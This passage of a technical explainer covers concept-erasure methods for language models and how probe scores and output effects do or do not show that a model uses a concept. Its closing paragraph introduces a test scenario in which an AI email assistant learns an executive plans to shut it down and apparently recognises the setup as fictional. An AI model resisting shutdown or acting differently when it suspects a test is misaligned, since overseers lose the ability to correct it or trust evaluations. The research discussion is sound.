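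Reducing the difference between the two classes' covariances, as well as matching their averages, lowered the 18 points to about 9. In the five-number example, the last two coordinates have a covariance of +1 for plural words and −1 for singular words. Deleting the two directions in which the covariances differ most deletes both coordinates, which removes both Z and A. Deleting only the fifth coordinate would have removed Z and kept A.

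The amount that a nonlinear probe recovers depends on the probe and its training data. Avitan and colleagues also tested CelebA, using 1,200 training images per attribute, and reported that LEACE and INLP left only 4 to 7 points. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* trained its probes on roughly 23,000 images and found strong leakage. The two studies used different measures, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but a probe trained on little data can easily make an erasure look better than it is. The choice of probe affected the results in the chest X-ray experiments. For two of the encoders, the AUROC within diagnosis groups was 0.671 and 0.648 with a procedure that sometimes selected logistic regression, and 0.723 and 0.731 with neural networks alone.

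### Erasers that target nonlinear probes

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) extends the covariance condition to nonlinear functions. LEACE makes every coordinate's covariance with the concept zero. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) instead adds up squared covariances between nonlinear functions of the activation and functions of the concept. In the example above, the function x₄x₅ has a large covariance with number. The choice of kernels determines which functions are included. If the kernels are rich enough (called "characteristic"), HSIC is zero only when the activation and the concept are statistically independent, in which case no probe of any kind can succeed.

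In each round, Obliviator trains an encoder to lower the HSIC between its output and the concept while keeping the output dependent on the original activation and, where available, on the labels of a task worth preserving. It then selects functions of the output that covary with the information to be preserved and have zero covariance with the concept, and passes these to the next round.

The researchers tested the method on biographies, with gender as the concept and classification into 28 professions as the task, and on two collections of tweets, with race as the concept. They trained several types of nonlinear probe and reported the highest accuracy. On BERT, Obliviator reduced probe accuracy to close to chance on all three datasets. The best competing method left accuracy 12 to 14 points above chance when BERT had been fine-tuned for the task, and 8 to 12 points above when it had not.

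The guarantee applies only if HSIC is exactly zero over the whole population. Obliviator minimises an estimate from a finite sample, and Akbari and colleagues assume that any dependence is smooth enough for the estimate to detect. They found that unrepresentative samples worsened the trade-off between erasing race and preserving sentiment.

Avitan and colleagues' MANCE instead edits the activations against a neural probe that it retrains along the way. Their strongest version, MANCE++, first runs LEACE and the covariance step. They compared methods under a limit on how far the edit could lower a probe's accuracy on a second concept, such as profession when the target was gender. The table gives the fresh probe's average accuracy above the most common label, in percentage points:

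| Eraser | Limit of 1 point | Limit of 10 points | At chance, 10-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 13.6 | 8 of 39 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 2.7 | 17 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 0.0 | 35 of 39 |

These averages leave out cases where a method broke the limit, including 6 of the 39 cases for MANCE++ at the 1-point limit. The paper gives two different counts for Obliviator at that limit, 13 cases in one place and all 39 in another, so its row is less certain than the others. For iterative methods, the researchers reported whichever step came closest to chance on the test data, which makes the results look somewhat better. MANCE edits against small neural networks, so testing it with a small neural network somewhat favors it. Avitan and colleagues describe the scores as measurements under one probing protocol, not as a guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable.

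In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an activation into a code and then reconstructs the activation from it. Their decoder receives the concept's label along with the code, so the code doesn't need to contain the concept. The training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the HSIC between code and concept. In the five-number example, a perfect encoder would output (S, A), and the decoder could rebuild (2Z, Z, S, A, AZ) from that code and Z.

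Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the concept, the code retains as much information about the activation as any concept-free code could. The theorem assumes independence, and by definition no probe can recover the concept from an independent code, so the theorem shows only that nothing else is lost. The researchers say that training on finite data may not meet these conditions. The proof also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the activation, which is false for the biographies because gender correlates with profession. In their simulations, small departures from independence did only a little damage.

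Avitan and colleagues point out that Obliviator's output may have a different number of dimensions from the original activation. This would limit its use for interpretability, because a researcher couldn't put the output back into the model to see what the model does. The autoencoder's code has the same problem, though decoding every code with one fixed label would give an activation of the original size.

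### Soft filters

Some edits shrink directions without deleting them. Razdan and Balamurugan studied one based on a conceptor, a matrix C computed from the covariance of activations in which a trait is present. Multiplying by I − C shrinks the directions in which those activations vary most. A direction with variance λ is multiplied by

1 / (1 + α²λ)

where α is a setting called the aperture. This factor is small when α²λ is large but never reaches zero for a finite aperture, so the filter is invertible. If it shrinks a coordinate from 2Z to 0.2Z, a new linear probe can multiply its weight by ten and get the same score as before.

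Across the experiment's three models and seven traits, newly trained linear probes averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.893 both before and after the filter. LEACE lowered the average to 0.663 and INLP with 20 deleted directions lowered it to 0.669, while deleting one random direction left it at 0.893. The old probe could have given a different result, because its weights and threshold no longer match the filtered activations.

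### Which reader counts

Suppose the filter had shrunk the coordinate to 0.002Z. A newly trained probe could still recover number by using a weight a thousand times larger, barring noise and rounding. The model's later layers would receive a thousandth of the original signal and, because their weights are unchanged, might behave as if number were gone. Researchers disagree about whether to call such an erasure a failure.

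People who work on privacy and fairness generally care whether a newly trained probe can recover an erased concept. Akbari and colleagues describe the goal of concept erasure as protection against all adversaries. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* considers a scenario in which several hospitals share activations computed from X-rays. One hospital knows which of its own patients had chest tubes, trains a classifier on their activations and applies it to the other hospitals' patients. That classifier is a newly trained probe, and the other hospitals have no control over its design.

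*LEACE* argues that traces also matter in interpretability, because we can be sure the model isn't getting number from an activation only if the activation has no trace of it.

The opposing view is that a fresh probe shows what someone could learn from the activation, while interpretability researchers want to know what the existing model reads from it. *LEACE* also supports this side. It cites evidence that networks encode features in linear subspaces and suggests that nonlinear erasure may therefore be unnecessary in deep networks. It also conjectures that no tractable edit can block every nonlinear reader without damaging the activation, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, an activation might contain a concept in encrypted form, which a model without the key could not use.

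The importance of nonlinear traces depends largely on whether trained networks use them. In the five-number example, two standard hidden units could detect the trace. One outputs x₄ + x₅ when that sum is positive and zero otherwise, and the other does the same for −(x₄ + x₅). Their outputs add up to 2 for plural words and 0 for singular ones. A neural probe can learn these units from labelled examples, so its success doesn't show whether the model already has them. Evidence that networks usually encode features linearly makes such units less likely to matter, but it can't rule them out in a particular model.

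The case for a strict standard is stronger if training continues after the edit, because a model fine-tuned on edited activations can adapt to them just as a probe does. *LEACE* leaves open whether a network trained with erasure in place would learn to store the concept nonlinearly.

One compromise is the validation probe, which Canby and colleagues use to judge interventions. The researcher trains it on unedited activations, using data not used for the erasure. Its weights, like the model's, do not adapt to the edit. It may still detect a copy of the concept that the model ignores, or miss one that the model uses.

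## Output effects: what a change in predictions shows

A researcher can test whether a model still uses grammatical number by comparing its predictions with and without the edit. The researcher first runs the model on "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies" and records its predictions. The researcher then runs it on the same sentence again, but replaces h, the chosen layer's activation at "boy", with the edited h' and lets the remaining layers finish the computation. The output effect is the difference between the two sets of predictions. The edit must have caused this difference, because nothing else differs between the runs, but it is harder to establish whether the loss of number caused it.

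### Measuring the change

The simplest measure is the drop in the correct word's probability. Another is the logit difference, the model's score for "goes" minus its score for "go", which equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities of all words before the edit, p, with those after it, q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(word) · ln[p(word) / q(word)]

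It is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Task accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model ranks the correct answer first.

These measures can disagree. Suppose a model considers only four words for the gap, and three different edits change its probabilities as follows:

| Edit | goes | go | drives | of | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
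| None | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 2.30 | 0 |
| Weakens number | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| General damage | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 2.30 | 1.60 |
| Reshuffles other words | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 2.30 | 0.52 |

The edit that weakens number leaves "goes" barely ahead of "go", but accuracy doesn't change because "goes" still ranks first. General damage makes "of" the model's top prediction, which lowers accuracy and gives the largest KL divergence. The logit difference stays the same because "goes" is still ten times as likely as "go". The last edit changes only the KL divergence.

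The logit difference is the most direct of these measures for a question about grammatical number. But it covers only the pair of words the researcher chose and can miss general damage entirely, so researchers need another measure as well.

An edit that corrects as many predictions as it spoils leaves accuracy unchanged, but KL divergences can't cancel out when averaged over prompts because they are never negative. When Elazar and colleagues erased phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer, accuracy barely moved and the average KL divergence was only 0.01. The steady accuracy was therefore not the result of large changes in opposite directions.

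KL divergence also depends on which distribution comes first. KL(p‖q) increases more when a likely word becomes unlikely than when an unlikely word becomes likely. Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, wanted to penalise both changes when looking for a gender direction in the 2021 model GPT-J, so he added KL(p‖q) to KL(q‖p). To test deletions, he used pairs of prompts such as "her favorite color is" and "his favorite color is". The score was the fraction by which the deletion reduced the gap in log probability between the two prompts, so a score of 1 means the gap disappeared.

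### Three models with the same probe results

In the earlier five-number activation h = (2Z, Z, S, A, AZ), Z is grammatical number and S is tense (+1 for past, −1 for present). A researcher sets the first coordinate to zero, which leaves (0, Z, S, A, AZ). Suppose three models compute their predictions from this activation, each using the function σ to convert a logit into the probability of the plural or past-tense answer.

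| Logit | What the model predicts | Probability of the right answer before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | number | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 2·h₂ | number | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2·h₃ | tense | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Before the edit, every logit is 2 or −2, so each model gives its favored answer a probability of σ(2) = 0.88. Probes can't distinguish the models, because all three receive the same activation. In each case, the old probe on the first coordinate is at chance, and a fresh linear probe recovers number perfectly from the second coordinate.

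The output effect shows that the model with logit h₁ depended on the deleted coordinate. It does not show that the edit erased number, which is still in the second coordinate. The other two models stay at 0.88 for different reasons. The model with logit 2·h₂ gets number from the copy the edit missed, while the tense model never used number.

Deleting the second coordinate as well would distinguish the two models, because the number model would fall to 0.50 and the tense model would stay at 0.88. But the researcher would need a readout to know a second copy existed. Even then, a model with logit 2·h₄·h₅ would keep predicting number correctly from the trace that linear probes can't detect.

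### From a changed prediction to a used concept

Researchers who infer use from an output effect rely on an argument with three premises:

1. The edit removed the concept from the activation.
2. The edit removed nothing else that the prediction depends on.
3. The prediction changed.

An erasure experiment establishes only that the prediction changed, so researchers who conclude that the model used the concept are relying on further assumptions. *Position* (2026), a paper calling on interpretability researchers to disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims, lists complete removal of the concept as an assumption that studies using probes commonly make. For studies that replace activations, it adds the assumptions that the output measure reflects the property of interest and that the intervention does not switch on dormant parallel circuits.

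How much the first premise matters depends on the result. If the prediction changes, partial removal is enough to show that the model uses the concept. For example, the change in prediction showed that the model with logit h₁ used number, even though a copy survived the edit. If the prediction stays the same, the researcher can conclude that the model doesn't use the concept there only if the removal was complete.

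The second premise matters most when the prediction changes. An edit that deleted the first and third coordinates would reduce the tense model's accuracy to chance, and a researcher who thought the edit affected only number would wrongly conclude that the model used number. Researchers guard against this mistake with control erasures, edits of matched size that remove something unrelated.

A change in a model's output, such as a drop in performance, is evidence that an edit removed a concept only if the researcher already has good reason to think that the model uses the concept at that point. Suppose the model does not use grammatical number for a prediction. The output will then stay the same whether the edit removed number completely or missed it, and any change that does appear must have another cause, so neither result shows whether number is gone. Even when an output effect is evidence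 of removal, it covers only the copy of the concept that the model uses.

Swapping one concept for another can show that a model uses the concept, because the swap should produce a specific new answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" in the lens coordinates while Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked out how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The answer changed from 8 to 6. General damage could also stop a model from answering 8, but it would rarely make the model answer 6. Across 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate fact, the predicted new answer ranked first after such swaps in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

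The swap might also have worked because the vector for "ant" overlaps with the one for "6". To test this, the Anthropic team swapped the vectors for the answers. In the median case, swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swaps of the answers. This suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer.

### Amnesic probing

In 2020, Elazar and colleagues ran a version of this experiment, which they called amnesic probing, on BERT. They used INLP to erase six linguistic properties from the last-layer activations, then passed the edited activations to BERT's word-prediction step and measured accuracy and KL divergence. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

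Accuracy at predicting words was about 94% before any edit. All figures in the table are percentages:

| Property erased | Most common label | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
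| Named-entity type | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Phrase start | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Phrase end | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Their best-known finding is that a property's probe accuracy did not correlate with its importance for predicting words (p = 0.871). With only six properties, the test could have detected only a very strong correlation. It also used raw probe accuracy, which overstates how well the probe detects named entities, since guessing the most common label already scores 86.1%. The gain in probe accuracy over guessing the most common label has a rank correlation of about 0.77 with the drop in word-prediction accuracy, compared with about −0.09 for raw probe accuracy.

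The individual cases support the finding better than the correlation does. Erasing named entities lowered BERT's prediction accuracy by 11 points, although the probe had beaten guessing by only 7. Erasing phrase starts did not lower accuracy at all, although the probe had beaten guessing by 26 points.

These results come from a setting in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers masked the word, accuracy before erasure was 57.7%. Erasing information about phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%, while random deletion lowered it to 57.3%. The effect is small, but BERT may use phrase boundaries to predict a masked word even though it appears not to use them when the word is visible.

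Erasing coarse part of speech in the masked setting lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions and from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners such as "the", but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. Random deletion slightly raised accuracy on determiners. After the erasure, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final" in some sentences. Such errors would be expected if the model had lost part-of-speech information.

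### A re-run with more precise erasers

The random control reveals a weakness in the result for grammatical role. INLP deleted so many directions that deleting the same number at random would have caused most of the damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the experiment for grammatical role and the two part-of-speech properties, comparing INLP with LEACE and mean projection. Mean projection takes the difference between each label's average activation and the average for the other labels, then projects out all those differences at once.

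INLP needed 779 projections for grammatical role, while the other methods needed 41. The table gives word accuracy after each erasure, with accuracy after the matching random deletion in brackets. Accuracy before any edit was again 94%.

| Eraser | Grammatical role | Fine-grained part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 9% (5%) | 15% (5%) | 73% (90%) |
| Mean projection | 79% (94%) | 65% (94%) | 87% (94%) |
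| LEACE | 87% (94%) | 71% (94%) | 90% (94%) |

With INLP, random deletion lowered accuracy more than erasing grammatical role or fine-grained part of speech did, so the experiment provides no evidence that BERT uses either. This reverses the 2020 result for fine-grained part of speech, where the gap between 12.3% and 56.5% had looked like strong evidence. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference to random factors in INLP, which needed more projections this time. With mean projection and LEACE, random deletion had almost no effect, and erasing each of the three properties lowered accuracy.

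The apparent importance of each property changed as well. The estimated drop in performance from erasing grammatical role shrank from 85 points with INLP to 7 with LEACE, and erasing fine-grained part of speech now caused the largest drop.

A probe score is weak evidence of how much an edit changes the output, as the two more precise methods show. After either mean projection or LEACE, a linear probe identified grammatical role with 14.33% accuracy, close to the 11.44% from guessing the most common label. Yet word accuracy fell by 14.6 points after mean projection and by 7.3 after LEACE. One likely reason is that mean projection changed the activations more. The average cosine similarity between original and edited activations (1 means that they point the same way) ranged from 0.80 to 0.91 across the three properties for mean projection, and from 0.89 to 0.95 for LEACE.

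LEACE's smaller figure may not be the true effect of erasing these properties, since LEACE may leave nonlinear traces that BERT can still use. The re-run is better evidence that BERT uses these properties than of how much it uses them.

Both studies also tested the second premise by adding the correct labels to the edited activations and training a new word-prediction step. If the edit removed only the property, the labels should make up for the loss. In the re-run, accuracy returned to about 97% for all three properties after mean projection or LEACE. After INLP, it reached only 87% for grammatical role, so INLP had destroyed other information too. The 97% scores exceed the original 94%, which shows that the labels and extra training do more than replace what the edit removed. A full recovery therefore doesn't prove that the edit removed only the property.

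Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reported a single run for each condition and studied only BERT. They could not obtain the data for the other three properties.

### Deleting lens directions

Deleting the lens vector for "8" tends to lower the score for "8" whether or not the model was reasoning with that number. For this reason, the Anthropic team kept the vectors for the unedited model's ten most likely output words when they projected out the most active lens vectors. They call this edit suppressing the J-space, their name for the activations that a small number of lens vectors can jointly produce.

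They tested this suppression on fourteen tasks, using three bands of layers of different widths. Even with the widest band, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to normal on answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether sentences were grammatical and finding answers in a passage. But it fell well below an unedited Haiku 4.5 on translation, summarisation, analogies, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets.

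The researchers interpret this as a division between routine processing and flexible reasoning. The choice of measure could account for part of the pattern, because a model can lose much of its preference for the right option in a multiple-choice question and still rank it first, while small errors are more likely to show in a summary or a sonnet. This is a harder way to explain the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Suppression reduced the model's performance much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered the same problems directly. This fits the team's explanation that written steps replace intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to hold in the J-space.

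The team also ran the suppression on ordinary text and measured how often the edited and unedited models agreed on the most likely next word, which can be done without knowing the correct answers. At most positions, predictions changed much less than they did on the two-step questions. Where they did change, the edited model often produced something fluent but generic, as though it no longer had information about the passage's topic or setting.

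#### Ranking lenses by their effect on answers

The developers of the R-lens, a variant of the Jacobian lens, used deletion to compare methods of finding directions. Building a Jacobian lens requires tracing derivatives backwards from the last layer, and errors can accumulate on the way. The R-lens simplifies this calculation, for example by treating the divisor in each normalisation step as a constant.

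The developers took 30 two-step questions and identified the unspoken intermediate word in each, such as "Mars" in a question about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. At the second-to-last token of the prompt, they deleted the direction that the R-lens, the Jacobian lens or the logit lens assigns to that word. They sampled eight answers to each question before and after the deletion, had GPT-5.4 nano grade them, and compared how much accuracy fell for each lens.

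Deleting the R-lens directions at every layer caused a larger loss than deleting the other directions, on every model tested. Editing only the first half of the layers gave the same result on all but two smaller mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. The R-lens had its clearest advantage on the largest model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

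Readouts couldn't have produced this ranking. After each deletion, the lens that supplied the direction gives the word a raw score of zero, so all three lenses score the same when each is used to check its own deletion. Using one lens to check all three deletions would favour directions similar to its own. The model's answers come from the same computation in every condition and don't depend on any lens, so they can be used to compare all three.

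That standard measures how much the answer depends on what the edit deleted, which isn't quite the same as how well the direction represents "Mars". A direction that mixed "Mars" with other information needed for the answer could cause a larger loss than one that represented only "Mars". The sample is also small. Eight answers to the same question are not independent tests. With 30 questions and accuracy near 50%, the choice of questions alone could give a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

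### Replacing a value instead of deleting it

Causal abstraction is a formal framework for testing whether a network implements a simpler causal model, such as "the subject's number determines the verb's number". The researcher proposes which part of the activation corresponds to the variable "number". In an interchange intervention, the researcher then runs the network on one sentence, replaces that part of the activation with its value from a run on another sentence, and checks whether the output matches what the simpler model predicts.

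In the five-number example, copying the first coordinate from a plural sentence into a singular one changes (−2, −1, S, A, −A) to (2, −1, S, A, −A). The model with logit h₁ then gives the plural verb a probability of 0.88, as the hypothesis predicts. The model with logit 2·h₂ gives it only 0.12, so that model does not use the first coordinate to determine number. Deleting the coordinate would also have distinguished these two models, but the simple causal model makes no prediction about a subject with no number.

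A success rate from such tests depends on which interventions the researcher tries. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) therefore treats the reported score as an average over a stated population of interventions. In the Anthropic experiments, the researchers swapped concepts such as "France" and "China" in 16 kinds of question, including ones about capitals, languages and continents, with 12 swaps for each kind. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 of the 192 trials. Swaps worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words, so a test on countries alone would have given a much higher score.

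### Using the model's predictions in place of a probe

Guerner, Svete and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, measure how much of a concept remains after erasure without training a classifier. They split each activation into h∥, the part inside the subspace that is supposed to hold the concept, and h⊥, the rest, which erasure keeps. The obvious measure is the mutual information between h⊥ and the next word's grammatical number, which is how many bits of information h⊥ contains about whether that word is singular or plural.

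Correlations distort this measure. In a toy case, a model uses the verb "walk" only in the plural, with probability 0.3, and the verb "go" only in the singular, with probability 0.7. Even if an edit removes number perfectly, h⊥ still indicates which verb is coming, and the verb gives 0.88 bits of information about number. Reducing this to zero would require erasing the choice of verb as well.

To break the correlation, Guerner and colleagues pair each h⊥ with an h∥ drawn independently from another context:

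q(h⊥, h∥) = p(h⊥) · p(h∥)

They then compute how much information h⊥ still carries about the grammatical number of the word the model predicts. Suppose the first coordinate of the five-coordinate activation is h∥ and the other four make up h⊥. For the model with logit h₁, the remaining information is zero, because the randomly drawn first coordinate decides the verb. For the model with logit 2·h₂, it is 0.47 bits, which is all the information about number that this model's predictions carried before h∥ was drawn at random. In both cases, a probe would recover number perfectly from h⊥.

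The framework sets two conditions for completeness, which is how fully an edit removes the concept. All the information about the concept should be in h∥, and none should be in h⊥. Two more conditions cover selectivity, which is how little else the edit changes. Given the concept's value, h⊥ should keep all other information about the next word, and h∥ should contain none of it.

Guerner and colleagues applied these measures to GPT-2, a 2019 model. For English verb number, LEACE found a single direction that held only about half the information. In a French version of the model, LEACE erased about 30% of the information about grammatical gender. The researchers could not tell whether correlated features or nonlinear encoding caused the shortfall.

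Replacing the value of that one direction with one from a plural context still made the model prefer the plural English verb in roughly 90% of cases. A successful intervention therefore does not imply that the direction contains the whole concept.

### What an output effect licenses

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy to set limits on such conclusions. The lowest level covers correlations, such as a probe's ability to predict grammatical number from a layer. The next covers the average effects of interventions, such as a fall in verb agreement after an erasure. The highest covers counterfactuals about a particular case, such as whether the model would have written "go" in this sentence if it had lacked the subject's number. Evidence from one level does not by itself support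 a claim at a higher one.

On this account, an erasure experiment supports the claim that the edit tested, at that layer, changes the chosen measure on average over the prompts used. It does not show that the model has no other route to the same answer, or that the deleted direction is the only one that matters. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take roughly half of them to be stronger than the evidence allowed. They caution that their classification relied on verbs such as "encodes", which may reflect the field's conventions more than a deliberate causal claim.

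A neural network's computation is usually repeatable, so a researcher can run the same sentence with and without the edit and observe both results, which is impossible with a patient who either took a drug or didn't. But Joshi and colleagues argue, in effect, that a counterfactual also requires a decision about what to hold fixed. "The same sentence without number" could mean setting one coordinate of an activation to zero, or also removing number from every later layer. They list the question of when replacing an activation amounts to a true counterfactual as an open problem.

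A more practical limit is that results may not generalise to other prompts. Fabien's gender direction passed output tests on new sentence patterns and on French sentences, although its training sentences were all in English. In later experiments, the method for finding such directions worked much less well on ordinary web text with the pronouns and names swapped. Deleting the gender direction also did not consistently reduce bias on benchmarks designed to measure it.

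## When the output changes for another reason

An erasure can change a model's predictions even when the model never used the concept. The edit may delete something else along with the concept, or it may leave the activation with values that no real input produces. If the erased direction came from the model's output words, the edit may only stop the model from outputting those words. These false positives have different causes, so a control that catches one can miss another.

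### Directions that mix two concepts

The tense model in the five-number example computes its logit as 2·h₃ and does not use grammatical number. Suppose a researcher's direction for grammatical number is (e₁ + e₃)/√2, where e₁ and e₃ are unit vectors along the first and third coordinates. For a plural past-tense word (Z = S = 1), the activation's coordinate along this direction is (2 + 1)/√2. Projecting out the direction subtracts 1.5 from the first and third numbers each. The third number falls from 1 to −0.5, so the logit falls from 2 to −1 and the probability of the past tense from 0.88 to 0.27.

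For any word, the edit leaves S/2 − Z in the third coordinate, so the logit becomes S − 2Z, whose sign depends only on number. The edited model predicts the present tense for every plural word and the past tense for every singular one, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. The edit has made the calculation depend on number, which it didn't before. Splitting the results by the concept's value shows this.

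Kumar and colleagues proved that a max-margin probe, which places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples, can easily arrive at a mixed direction. In one example, four words each have a number feature and a tense feature. The plural words are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the singular words are (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The sign of the number feature classifies all four correctly, and tense is uncorrelated with whether a word is plural. But a probe that uses only the number feature leaves two words, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), at a distance of 1 from its boundary. Tense agrees with number on those two words, which is enough for a probe that weights both features equally to increase the smallest distance to √2. This is the largest possible, so training settles on (1, 1)/√2.

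Once INLP's first projection has mixed the two features, later rounds cannot separate them again. Each round that finds a new direction also shrinks the activations, so enough rounds can destroy all the information in them. The proof assumes that the network is fixed, that both labels have two values, and that the concept and the task start out in separate coordinates. Real activations rarely separate the two so cleanly, but Kumar and colleagues chose these conditions because they should make it easy for a probe to isolate the concept.

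Their 2022 experiments covered natural language inference, sentiment analysis, tweets and a synthetic task. As the correlation between task and concept increased, INLP removed more of the features that the task needed, until the task classifier was no more accurate than chance. The researchers also applied INLP to a classifier that did not use the concept. Whatever the correlation, the classifier either became less accurate or began to use the concept. Someone using amnesic probing would wrongly take the loss of accuracy as evidence that the original classifier had used the concept.

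On the four-word sample, LEACE would leave tense unchanged, because it subtracts along the covariance between activation and label, which has no tense component here. If the plural words were more often in the past tense, LEACE would have to alter the tense feature too, to equalise its average across singular and plural words. Balancing tense across singular and plural words therefore keeps LEACE from altering the tense feature, but an erasure that relies on a max-margin probe can still alter it.

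### The value that replaces the concept

Every ablation replaces the value it removes with another. Projecting out a direction sets the coordinate along it to zero, while other methods use the coordinate's average or its value on a randomly chosen input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt performance. Deletion takes away information the model needed, and is the only one of the two that shows the model was using what the edit removed. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts later layers in a state they weren't trained for.

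To see the difference, compare the number model, whose logit is h₁, with a new version of the tense model. The new version has an extra unit that sets the tense logit to zero whenever the first coordinate lies between −1 and 1. Real words always have 2 or −2 there, so the unit never acts on them. The table gives the average KL divergence between the original and edited predictions when a researcher replaces only the first coordinate:

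| Replacement value | Number model | Tense model with extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (also the mean) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Resampled from another word | 0.76 | 0 |
| Best constant for each model | 0.33 | 0 |

Replacing the coordinate with zero has the same effect on both models, although only one of them uses number. The tense model's output changes because zero lies in a gap between the two values that occur naturally. Resampling avoids that gap, but it exaggerates the effect on the number model, because half the time it supplies the wrong number and the model assigns high probability to the wrong verb.

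The last row uses Li and Janson's method, optimal ablation, which substitutes the single constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to its original ones. A constant carries no information about the input, so the deletion is complete. If the replacement is instead drawn at random, independently of the input, its expected loss is an average of the losses from different constants, so it can't be lower than the loss from the best constant. Any loss beyond that of the best constant therefore comes from spoofing. Li and Janson find the constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. They acknowledge that even the best constant may give the model false information.

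They tested the method on GPT-2-small, a 2019 model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". They ablated attention heads and MLP blocks (the parts of a layer that process each position separately) one at a time. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero replacement, 33.0% of the loss from mean replacement and 17.7% of the loss from resampling. Most of the importance that the older methods assigned to a typical component was therefore due to spoofing.

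The replacement can also come from a matched input, such as the same sentence with different names. This usually keeps the activation realistic, but someone has to design the matching inputs for each task. Li and Janson found that this method's ranking of components had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from optimal ablation, and 0.590 with the ranking from zero replacement.

Replacing neurons with their mean values isn't always safer than setting them to zero. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) edited large groups of neurons (single coordinates of the activation) in Llama-3.2-3B and measured perplexity, which rises as a model assigns lower probability to the words that actually come next. Setting the neurons to zero raised perplexity by 4.6 to 5.8 points, while replacing them with their means raised it by 7.4 to 8.8. Trying more than one replacement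 value takes little extra work, and an effect that appears with only one of them is suspect.

### Waking a dormant pathway

In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described an illusion in which an edit changes the output through a part of the network that is normally inactive. It requires one direction that carries the concept but does not affect the output, and another that affects the output but stays constant on real inputs, so it carries no information about the concept. A direction halfway between the two looks like a representation of the concept that the model uses.

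Suppose the activation is (2Z, Z, D), where D is zero for every real word, and the logit for the plural verb is 2·h₂ + 3·D. The model gets grammatical number from the second coordinate and ignores the first. For a plural word, projecting out the direction halfway between the first and third coordinate axes turns (2, 1, 0) into (1, 1, −1). The logit falls from 2 to −1, and the probability of the plural verb falls from 0.88 to 0.27.

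Swapping values is no safer. Copying this direction's value from a plural word into a singular one changes (−2, −1, 0) to (0, −1, 2). The logit becomes 4, which raises the plural verb's probability to 0.98. The probability rises as predicted, which would normally be strong evidence that the model uses the concept there.

Testing each coordinate of the direction separately reveals the problem. Setting the first coordinate to zero has no effect because the model doesn't use it, and setting D to zero has no effect because it is already zero. Deleting both still leaves the logit at 2. Only projecting out the diagonal direction changes the output, because it moves part of the first coordinate's value into D. In a real network, a researcher can separate the part of a direction that later weights use from the part they don't, then test each. It also helps to check which components respond to the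 edit, and whether ordinary text ever produces the values those components take after it.

### Stopping the model from saying a word

Deleting a word's direction in the Jacobian lens can stop the model from saying the word even if no reasoning depended on that direction. The problem is worse when the model writes a long answer, because each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next. An edit that at first changed only the model's word choice could therefore change its decision.

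This matters for a result in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In a test scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down that day. While Claude read the prompt, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that it recognised the situation as artificial.

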